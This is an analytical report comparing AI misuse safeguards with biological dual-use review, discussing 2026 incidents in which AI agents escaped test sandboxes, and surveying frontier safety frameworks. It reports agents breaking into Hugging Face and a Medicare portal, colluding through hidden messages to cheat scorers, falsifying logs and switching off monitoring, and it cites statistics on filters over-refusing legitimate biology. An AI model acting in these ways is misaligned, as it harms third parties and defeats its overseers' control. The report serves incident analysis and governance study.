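**Refusal training** starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Developers train it to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals to help with weapons. People, or another AI system that follows written principles, then compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This changes how the model behaves but leaves the knowledge in its weights.

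**Classifiers** screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what to allow. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a second version that works in two stages. A detector that needs little compute monitors the calculations Claude already performs during each exchange. If it flags something, a more powerful classifier evaluates the question and answer together and determines whether to block them. The first stage can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm there leads only to a second check.

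The first version of the classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless questions, about 1 in 260, and raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second version refused 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to computing costs.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the second version and found one serious weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that no attack produced answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. These results are strong, but they come from Anthropic, which built the system and acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfect defences.

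Monitoring continues after the user has received an answer. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan in which a small model would scan conversations using little compute and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model, with people judging the difficult cases. Such checks cannot take back an answer, but they can reveal patterns across many questions, which the company can use to improve its classifiers. These patterns are hard to interpret because, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out, a legitimate scientist and someone who wants a biological weapon could ask many of the same questions.

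### Vetted access

One answer to that problem is to find out who is asking. Under vetted access, a company relaxes some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets these conditions for an organisation:

- It must prove its identity, and its research purpose must fit its institutional mission.
- It may use the service only for the work in its approved application, such as vaccine development or public-health research.
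- It needs channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees the access.
- It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers it necessary. Organisations that want its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apply separately. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends vetted access to government partners and developers of defences against biological threats, because OpenAI believes AI should give defenders an advantage.

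The ordinary safeguards stop some useful work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that they can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The program is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

A user of OpenAI's community forum complained in a post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that the safeguards blocked ordinary academic biology, and feared that vetted access would favour selected institutions over academics elsewhere, including in Brazil. One complaint cannot show how common the problem is, but a small university laboratory may well lack some of what OpenAI asks for, such as a named person responsible for insider threats.

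### How often safeguards stop honest researchers

Anthropic's figure of 0.05 per cent covers harmless questions of every kind, most of which presumably have nothing to do with pathogens. Biologists can face much higher rates. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. It gave each combination 61 tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a danger. One legitimate task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom.

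The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the dangerous ones. Nearly all refused the legitimate tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model started on the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filters blocked 40 per cent of the legitimate tasks and the model itself declined 4 per cent.

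The filters seem to have reacted to words such as "pathogen" more than to the biology. The comparison somewhat disfavors the filters, because the legitimate tasks contained many such words and the writers had kept obvious ones out of the dangerous tasks. Still, real scientists use those words, and an attacker has a reason to avoid them.

A second test found far fewer wrongful refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, created its 542 questions, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Models should answer 144 of them and refuse the other 398 when a member of the public asks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost all of the 52 models tested answered nearly every harmless question, and that the lowest score was 75 per cent. Refusal rates for the dangerous questions ranged from under 10 per cent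 to almost 100 per cent.

The results differ partly because the tests define legitimate requests differently. BioTIER's harmless questions are about safe biology or ask for general information about risky subjects. The legitimate tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are pieces of real research, and Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal system would never refuse one. BioTIER would withhold detailed methods for engineering viruses from the public, even though biologists use them every day. So some refusals that count as mistakes in one test might count as correct in the other.

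### Which steps of dual-use review do the safeguards resemble?

A dual-use review could lead scientists to drop a project, alter it, limit what they communicated about it, or restrict who received the results. The safeguards match these steps only partly:

| Safeguard | Closest step in dual-use review | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous training data | Altering the work | The removed knowledge usually still exists elsewhere |
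| Refusal training | Limiting communication | The model keeps the knowledge and may still reveal it |
| Classifiers | Limiting communication | Software makes a new decision for every exchange |
| Monitoring afterwards | None | Journals do not watch what readers do with a paper |
| Vetted access | Restricting readers | The user can keep asking for new material |

Removing data is a little like switching an experiment to a safer strain. Removing a whole field, such as virology, would come close to dropping the work. But the equivalent of dropping a project is deciding not to train a model or not to release it, and none of the five safeguards involves either decision.

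The most interesting match is vetted access, which gives sensitive details only to people who need them. The US government had no way to do this during the H5N1 dispute, but AI companies have built one for their own products. OpenAI can also stop answering an approved user's questions, whereas a journal would have little control over a paper after sending it to an approved reader.

Monitoring a deployed model's users has no real counterpart in DURC oversight. DURC committees reviewed projects every year, but they checked on the researchers, not on people who had read the results.

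The Frontier Model Forum also lists two experimental measures that no journal would consider. A developer could train a model on plausible but false instructions for making weapons, or secretly give slower and worse answers to a user it suspects of misuse. Either could badly mislead an honest scientist, as a deliberately false paper would.

Unlike most safeguards, dual-use review also included a discussion of whether a project's benefits justified its risks. A classifier that estimates whether an exchange breaks a rule cannot determine whether a particular vaccine project is worth the danger. Vetting comes closest, because the company at least considers what the work is for.

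### Proposals to bring dual-use rules into AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis went furthest in applying the DURC framework to language models, rewriting each of the NSABB's seven categories of dangerous research. For example, the category for changing which hosts a pathogen can infect became one for making attacks cheaper, so that a wider range of people can carry them out. The category for disrupting immunity became one for producing machine-written text faster than anyone can develop tools to detect it.

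The comparisons are ingenious but very loose. DURC covered a small part of biology, while almost any powerful language model would fit the rewritten categories, so the label would not help a developer decide which projects needed the most care. Grinbaum and Adomaitis see the label's value as partly symbolic, because it would show that society takes the technology seriously.

They recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, better training data, and hidden watermarks that identify machine-written text. They also want clear rules for dividing responsibility among developers, users and others. They warn against filtering so heavily that a model's language becomes sterile.

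Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, offer a narrower proposal. It is mainly for models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Their approach has five main criteria:

1. Test what a model can do, without tying the tests to a list of pathogens.
2. Give priority to capabilities that could lead to pandemics in people, or to similar outbreaks in animals or plants.
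3. Carry out the tests before deployment.
4. Design them for the type of model, since a model that produces genetic sequences cannot sit a written exam.
5. Decide in advance which results would be unacceptable and what the developer would then do.

They match the established categories of dual-use research to abilities that AI models have or might gain. For instance, defeating immunity corresponds to designing virus variants that evade existing immunity. They considered only this example on their list fully achieved and scientifically validated.

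The first criterion would avoid the gap in the 2014 DURC policy, which did not cover mousepox, because a test of whether a model can find ways around vaccines would not depend on the virus. However, finding out whether a dangerous design works could require making it, so researchers need harmless substitutes to test. Academics also tend to publish their models' weights, which makes later oversight harder.

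This proposal is more useful for deciding which models need safeguards than for classifying the safeguards. In the 2024 version, Pannu and colleagues asked whether a model made catastrophic harm more likely "regardless of human intent", so their tests cover accidents as well as misuse.

Marshall and colleagues bring the DURC label into the safeguards themselves. BioTIER has three tiers:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 questions) covers the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Developers should remove this material from training data, and models should refuse to discuss it. The only exception is for biosecurity specialists who pass extra vetting so that they can test the safeguards.
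- **Biomedical DURC** (149 questions) covers research knowledge with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse the public but help verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** (144 questions) covers harmless subjects and general information about risky ones. Models should always answer.

BioTIER's middle tier is the closest anyone has come to using DURC as a rule for chatbots, but it applies the term to questions, whereas the government applied it to research projects. The most dangerous tier also includes advice on avoiding the screening of DNA orders, which no legitimate project would set out to publish. A chatbot can therefore supply harmful knowledge that was never dual-use research, so a category for misuse safeguards has to be wider than DURC.

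### The case for including the safeguards

Misuse safeguards on deployed models fall outside biosecurity when judged by which control would prevent the harm. Anthropic listed its planned safeguards against misuse by users separately from those for protecting model weights, and the two lists have little in common. To protect the weights, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access, grant that access only temporarily, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. These measures could all work perfectly and an ordinary customer could still get dangerous advice. The customer is authorized to use the model, so the company has to control what the model tells them.

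A jailbreak complicates this argument because the user obtains an answer that the company meant to withhold. It is still closer to lying to a company that sells DNA than to burglary, because the AI company hands over the answer itself. Like the DNA seller, it needs to get better at deciding when to hand something over.

Stealing a vetted researcher's password is different because the intruder uses someone else's account, and the right response is ordinary security. A company that reserves some answers for certain people also has to stop others from stealing their access, which is presumably why OpenAI requires insider controls and prompt reports of unauthorised access.

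### The case against

Safeguards on a deployed model apply to every request, and the company can change them after release so that the model refuses questions it used to answer. A journal, by contrast, decides once whether to publish a paper, and a DURC committee did most of its work before a project began. Over three months of testing, SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 per cent after Google added new filters, while those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell.

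This difference is real, but it concerns timing, not the kind of harm. DURC communication plans also applied throughout a project. An editor and a classifier both control what a supplier tells people who are free to ask.

Continuous decisions need a different kind of oversight. A committee can spend weeks on one proposal and question the scientists, but a classifier must decide within moments, without follow-up questions about the purpose of the work. Even at Anthropic's low rate of wrongful refusals, a million harmless questions would lead to 500 of them. No committee could review them all, so users need a quick way to get mistakes corrected. Oversight bodies also need to test safeguards repeatedly, because a result may no longer hold a few months later.

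The provider of a deployed model is a company. DURC rules relied on the threat of withdrawing public funding, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge means little to privately funded AI developers. A university also reviews knowledge that its own scientists create, whereas a model mostly passes on and combines what other people have written.

The objection is right about enforcement. The DURC policy would lose its main penalty if it were applied to AI, and so far companies have set their own rules instead. The results vary widely. Marshall and colleagues want shared minimum standards because, without them, people who are refused an answer can ask a less careful provider.

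But the category is defined by how harm happens, so it does not depend on who owns the supplier. The DURC policy did not bind the journals that published the H5N1 papers either, and companies own many scientific journals. It also matters little that the provider did not discover the information, because a clear compilation can help an attacker even when every part of it is public.

**In some misuse, the model acts for the user.** The espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 wanted Claude to do the hacking more than it wanted to learn about hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of misuse safeguards covers both, since it includes preventing users from obtaining "information, actions, or assistance".

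Hacking is applied knowledge, but so is picking a lock, and nobody would call a burglary an information hazard. The people behind the campaign could have finished it knowing no more about computer security than when they started. Such misuse calls for limiting the agent's tools and requiring permission for risky steps, not publication review.

Biology still depends more on knowledge, at least until agents can run automated laboratories. The Forum suggests limiting how language models use specialised biological design tools, and requiring the laboratories to check their customers and the genetic sequences those customers order.

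### Where the safeguards belong

The third objection is right about only some of the safeguards. A safeguard that withholds dangerous information belongs under knowledge misuse. One that stops an agent from attacking a network on a user's orders belongs in the wider group of cases where a supplier has to decide what to provide and to whom, as in selling DNA. It does not belong with theft, because there is no intruder, or with accidents, because the user intends the harm.

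The same classifier may do both jobs, so a company need not build two systems, but it should test each job separately. A model that refuses to explain an attack might still carry one out if the user described each step as routine maintenance, and a test made up only of questions would not reveal this.

AI developers have more to gain from the timing of dual-use review than from its label or its list of experiments. Early review matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. Every open-weight model that SecureBio tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, so developers have to make the important decisions about training data and release before they publish the weights.

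## What counts as accidental exposure in frontier AI development?

AI developers can have accidents in much the same sense as laboratories. An event is an accident if it harms people or exposes them to harm, nobody intended this, and the work behind it was legitimate. By this definition, the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests were accidents. But an agent, unlike a virus, can search for a way out, so developers need methods from computer security as well as biosafety to contain it.

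### The laboratory test

A researcher may breathe in a virus at the bench, or a filter may fail and let contaminated air out of the building. A technician may also heat a culture to kill the bacteria but leave some alive, and a colleague may then handle the sample without protection because it is labeled as inactivated.

In each case, contact with the organism was unintended, and the laboratory had a good reason for its work. Both conditions are necessary. If the technician had left the bacteria alive on purpose, the infection would have been an attack. If terrorists accidentally infected themselves while growing anthrax, the work itself would be the problem, and safer equipment would only help them continue.

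An exposure caused by carelessness can still be accidental, because someone can skip a safety check without wanting anyone to fall ill. A researcher who breathes in a virus has been exposed even if no infection follows. Similarly, an AI agent that enters a stranger's computer has exposed the owner to harm even if it takes nothing.

The closest AI equivalent of a laboratory leak is a *containment failure*, in which an AI system acts or spreads beyond the limits set for it without anyone intending this.

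### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

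Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

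Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so they could cheat. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

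OpenAI found in its technical investigation that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared linked to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The incident meets both conditions for an accident. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and measuring a model's dangerous abilities before release is legitimate work. The exposed parties were Hugging Face and the customers whose data it held.

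### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, and the earliest dated from April.

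Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. Anthropic's instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access. The mistake resembles a failed inactivation, because everyone involved treated something live as if it were harmless.

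Three versions of Claude responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered whether the setting was real but wrongly concluded that it was not.
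- An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model best and Opus 4.7 worst. Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best but warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

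### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier case became public only in September. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

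Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its models "took actions we did not intend". The exposed party was Services Australia, which runs Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The Medicare incident is in one way more worrying than the other two because the agent was working on an ordinary research question, whereas the agents in the hacking tests were told to break into something and chose the wrong target. A developer therefore cannot prevent such accidents by isolating only its cybersecurity tests.

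### Later cases and uncertain totals

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case at Anthropic in September. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) also lists one at Meta. In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

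Nobody has published a reliable total. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleged that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. These figures count different things, because one incident can affect several organisations and an agent can leave its sandbox without attacking anyone.

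The frequency also varies with the test. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500, but Cross describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The rate in one setup is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. Still, even Anthropic's rate is high enough to cause repeated incidents at a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

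### Accidents without an outside break-in

A model can also act against instructions while employees use it for the company's own work. The developer is then the first to be exposed, like a researcher who breathes in a virus. Similarly, at the end of the Hugging Face incident, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to the state's lawsuit, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

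The harm may later spread beyond the company. If a model writes faulty code and employees do not notice the fault, customers may run it. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model covers the most serious version of this risk.

A developer might also release a model without its safeguards by mistake, for example by connecting the public service to a version meant for internal tests. This would be another kind of failed inactivation, since users would receive something dangerous that the developer believed was safe. If a user then got help with a weapon, the attack would be deliberate even though the release was accidental. The developer would have to investigate its release process and treat the answers the model had already given as possible knowledge misuse.

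No case of that kind appears to be public. Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models* describes a partial parallel. OpenAI avoids penalising bad reasoning in a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) during training, because the model might learn to hide it. However, the company accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models that it then released. The error didn't remove the models' safeguards, but it could have made one of the company's checks on them less reliable.

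Finally, an employee might publish model weights by mistake. The nearest known case is from March 2026. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that a badly configured website left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public. Five days later, a routine update included the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code. Neither leak is reported to have included weights. If one had, the whole public could have been exposed to them.

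| Event | Is it an accident? | Who is exposed? | Closest laboratory case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its test environment | Yes, unless someone told it to | The organisations it reaches and their customers | A leak from the building |
| A model acts against instructions in internal use | Yes, unless someone told it to | The developer, and later perhaps its customers | An infected worker |
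| A developer releases a model without its safeguards by mistake | The release is, but a user's later attack is not | Users and anyone they harm | A failed inactivation |
| An employee publishes weights by mistake | The publication is, but later misuse is not | Potentially everyone | A live sample sent to strangers |

The last two events show why a developer cannot assign each control to a single risk. For example, requiring two people to approve any transfer of weights would make theft harder and also give someone a chance to notice a mistaken upload.

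### Is an agent more like a germ or an intruder?

Unlike a germ, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a goal. They divided up the work and looked for weaknesses, as a team of human hackers would. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small falsified passages. If an employee had done all this, the company would call it an insider attack and treat it as a security matter.

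A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate gave a milder description. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do. Some agents also refused to take part. But entering a system without permission is an intrusion even if nothing is damaged, so an agent's caution doesn't answer the objection.

A better reply is that the category depends on what people intended. Biosafety already covers animals with their own aims. If a ferret in the H5N1 experiments had bitten a handler and escaped, the laboratory would have recorded an accident, even though the ferret presumably wanted to get out of its cage.

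Anthropic responded to the 2025 espionage campaign by banning the hackers' accounts. OpenAI had no hostile customer to ban after the Hugging Face attack, so it had to change its sandboxes, monitoring and training. The agents' actions were similar in the two cases, but the people's intentions and the remedies were different.

Suppose an outsider hides instructions on a web page, and an agent reads them and attacks a third company. The agent's developer would see much the same activity as in an accident, but this would be an attack because a person intended the harm. Classifying by human intent is sensible here too, although investigators might need weeks to find out which kind of event it was.

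Intent is much less useful for deciding how strong the containment must be. Unlike a biosafety cabinet, which has to withstand air currents and clumsy hands, a sandbox has to withstand an AI agent that studies it. OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Engineers should therefore test a sandbox as if a skilled intruder were inside it, even though they will record an escape as an accident.

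Unlike biologists, developers can also train the hazard to behave differently. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In a later test, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI, and developers will still want to test models without those protections.

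### Foreseeable accidents

California's lawsuit against OpenAI disputes that the Hugging Face incident was a mere accident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

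OpenAI's own account partly supports the state. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test but decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack.

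Even if California proves negligence, the event remains an accident under the test. If a laboratory ignores a failing filter and people fall ill, it has caused an accident through negligence, and a court can hold it responsible without showing that it intended the harm. The complaint could still affect whether the event meets the second condition, because work with a legitimate purpose may stop being legitimate if the method is dangerous enough. OpenAI's warnings came from its own systems, and its leaders apparently did not understand their importance, so the evidence so far suggests negligence rather than that kind of recklessness.

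### Laboratory accidents that AI makes more likely

AI can also contribute to ordinary laboratory accidents. Suppose a small company uses a language model to plan work with a bacterium, and an inexperienced employee becomes infected. This is a biosafety accident and not an AI containment failure, because the hazard is the bacterium and the model is only a tool. If the same model had broken into the supplier's computers to order the bacterium without being asked, there would have been an AI containment failure as well.

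GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policy on AI and biology has focused on deliberate misuse and has neglected accidents. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, so accidents may become more common even if the risk in each experiment stays the same. GovAI is particularly concerned about hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that work at the edge of the usual safety rules, though most of them mean no harm.

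The argument is plausible, but GovAI says only that the total risk "may" rise and doesn't estimate by how much. In the 2025 trial of beginners in a laboratory, most participants failed to complete the core tasks. That matters for judging whether they could build a weapon, but it offers little reassurance about accidental exposure, because someone can catch an infection during a project that never succeeds.

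GovAI recommends four steps to take first:

- Developers should require proof of biosafety standards before they give anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities.
- A central registry should record accidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors should consider biosafety when they decide whom to support.
- Self-driving laboratories should have physical containment standards, including rules on when an experiment must stop for review.

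The first proposal would add a biosafety certificate to the identity and purpose checks for vetted access. The certificate would show whether a researcher can do the work safely, which an honest beginner may not be able to do. Requiring it would also exclude some beginners who only want to ask questions, so a developer should probably require it for practical help with dangerous organisms but not for general biology.

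### How the two fields report incidents

A laboratory registered with the US Federal Select Agent Program must report any theft, loss or release of a listed agent to the government. AI developers have much more discretion over what they report. California law requires leading developers to report the most serious incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, but none of the break-ins in 2026 is known to have physically hurt anyone.

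The Medicare case shows how slow voluntary reporting can be. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, three months after the break-in. A reporting rule therefore has to specify who receives the report and when the developer must send it.

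OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to establish more facts first, but had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also supported mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The Australian government is considering such a rule.

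By then OpenAI had published disclosure rules. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the company promises in them to be open even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. Information Age describes deadlines of six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied even the longer deadline, counting from 12 August, it would have disclosed the Medicare incident before the end of that month.

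The strongest reason for making notification compulsory is that the exposed party often cannot count on noticing an incident itself. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the one it suffered. Laboratories are similarly better placed to recognise an exposure than their neighbours, who may not connect a fever with a laboratory nearby.

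AI developers are better placed than laboratories to trace an accident, because they usually have detailed records of what their agents did. A laboratory may never learn how someone became infected. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day on a similar search. The records are only useful if agents cannot alter them, so the falsified passages that METR found are important even though there were few of them.

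Near misses matter in both fields because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. GovAI's proposed registry covers only biological work, but a similar registry for AI could record events like the warnings at OpenAI in May and June. Existing public databases depend on what companies disclose. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, appeared a month after Anthropic had described the events.

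Inside the company, a report has to lead quickly to a decision. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. California alleges that on 20 September the company detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If the alert was severe enough for the new rule to apply, the rule did not work.

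METR wants independent investigators to examine what caused serious incidents, whether a particular part of training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower ones establishing the basic facts sooner. METR's own work at OpenAI shows why access and independence matter. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information, although METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, a concern that would not arise for investigators with a legal right to enter.

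## How would AI safety tiers look if the three risks were graded separately?

Separate grades would let a developer match each safeguard to the risk it reduces. A single level is less useful when two systems are equally dangerous for different reasons. Several developers already keep separate lists of safeguards against misuse, theft and accidents, but the main frameworks do not grade all three on separate scales. The grades would depend on one another, because most of a model's misuse safeguards do not carry over to a stolen copy.

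### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to grading risks separately. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High threshold could make existing paths to severe harm more dangerous, and a model at the Critical threshold could open new ones.

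The framework has separate lists of safeguards for malicious users, misaligned models and security. To show that the risk from malicious users is under control, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue, for example, that the model cannot act alone, follows instructions, would be noticed and stopped by overseers, or lacks the permissions to do harm. The security list includes staff access, layered defences and outside audits.

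A model that reaches the High threshold needs a different combination of these safeguards in each area:

| Area of ability | Against malicious users | Against a misaligned model | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Before external deployment | Not listed | Required |
| Cybersecurity | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment | Required |
| AI self-improvement | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

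The last row is surprising, because a model that is good at AI research would probably work inside the company with access to its code, where sabotage could do great damage. OpenAI partly fills the gap elsewhere in the framework. If a model at the High threshold in any area can also carry out long tasks without human direction, OpenAI might require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI separates the safeguards but does not grade them. Safeguards at the High threshold must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework has no stricter or looser version of that standard. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models and promised to halt development until it had. It also dropped its old "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its work. Any new scale should avoid that problem by attaching different safeguards to every grade.

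### The promised revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The company said that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It made the decision because of the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

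No finished revision appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework when it named Astra the company's first Critical model, and it described the stronger safeguards such a model needs. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

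Meanwhile, OpenAI's practice has moved closer to a graded system for containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training, when the company is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring and keeps frontier models off the live internet. Once employees or customers use the model, its alignment and the controls on the wider system matter more. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

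### Google DeepMind and the European Union

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates security from deployment safeguards. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, with more security for models that could automate AI research than for models that could help people make biological weapons. It covers misaligned models in a separate part. The framework therefore has a separate scale for security, but nothing comparable for the other two risks.

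The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to meet the code and a similar Californian law. It defines three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and for loss of control, and covers security in a separate chapter. OpenAI is still exploring how to assess a fourth risk, harmful manipulation.

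These tiers describe what a model can do. At the lowest tier for loss of control, for example, a model completes complex tasks reliably but performs well below human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. At the highest tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

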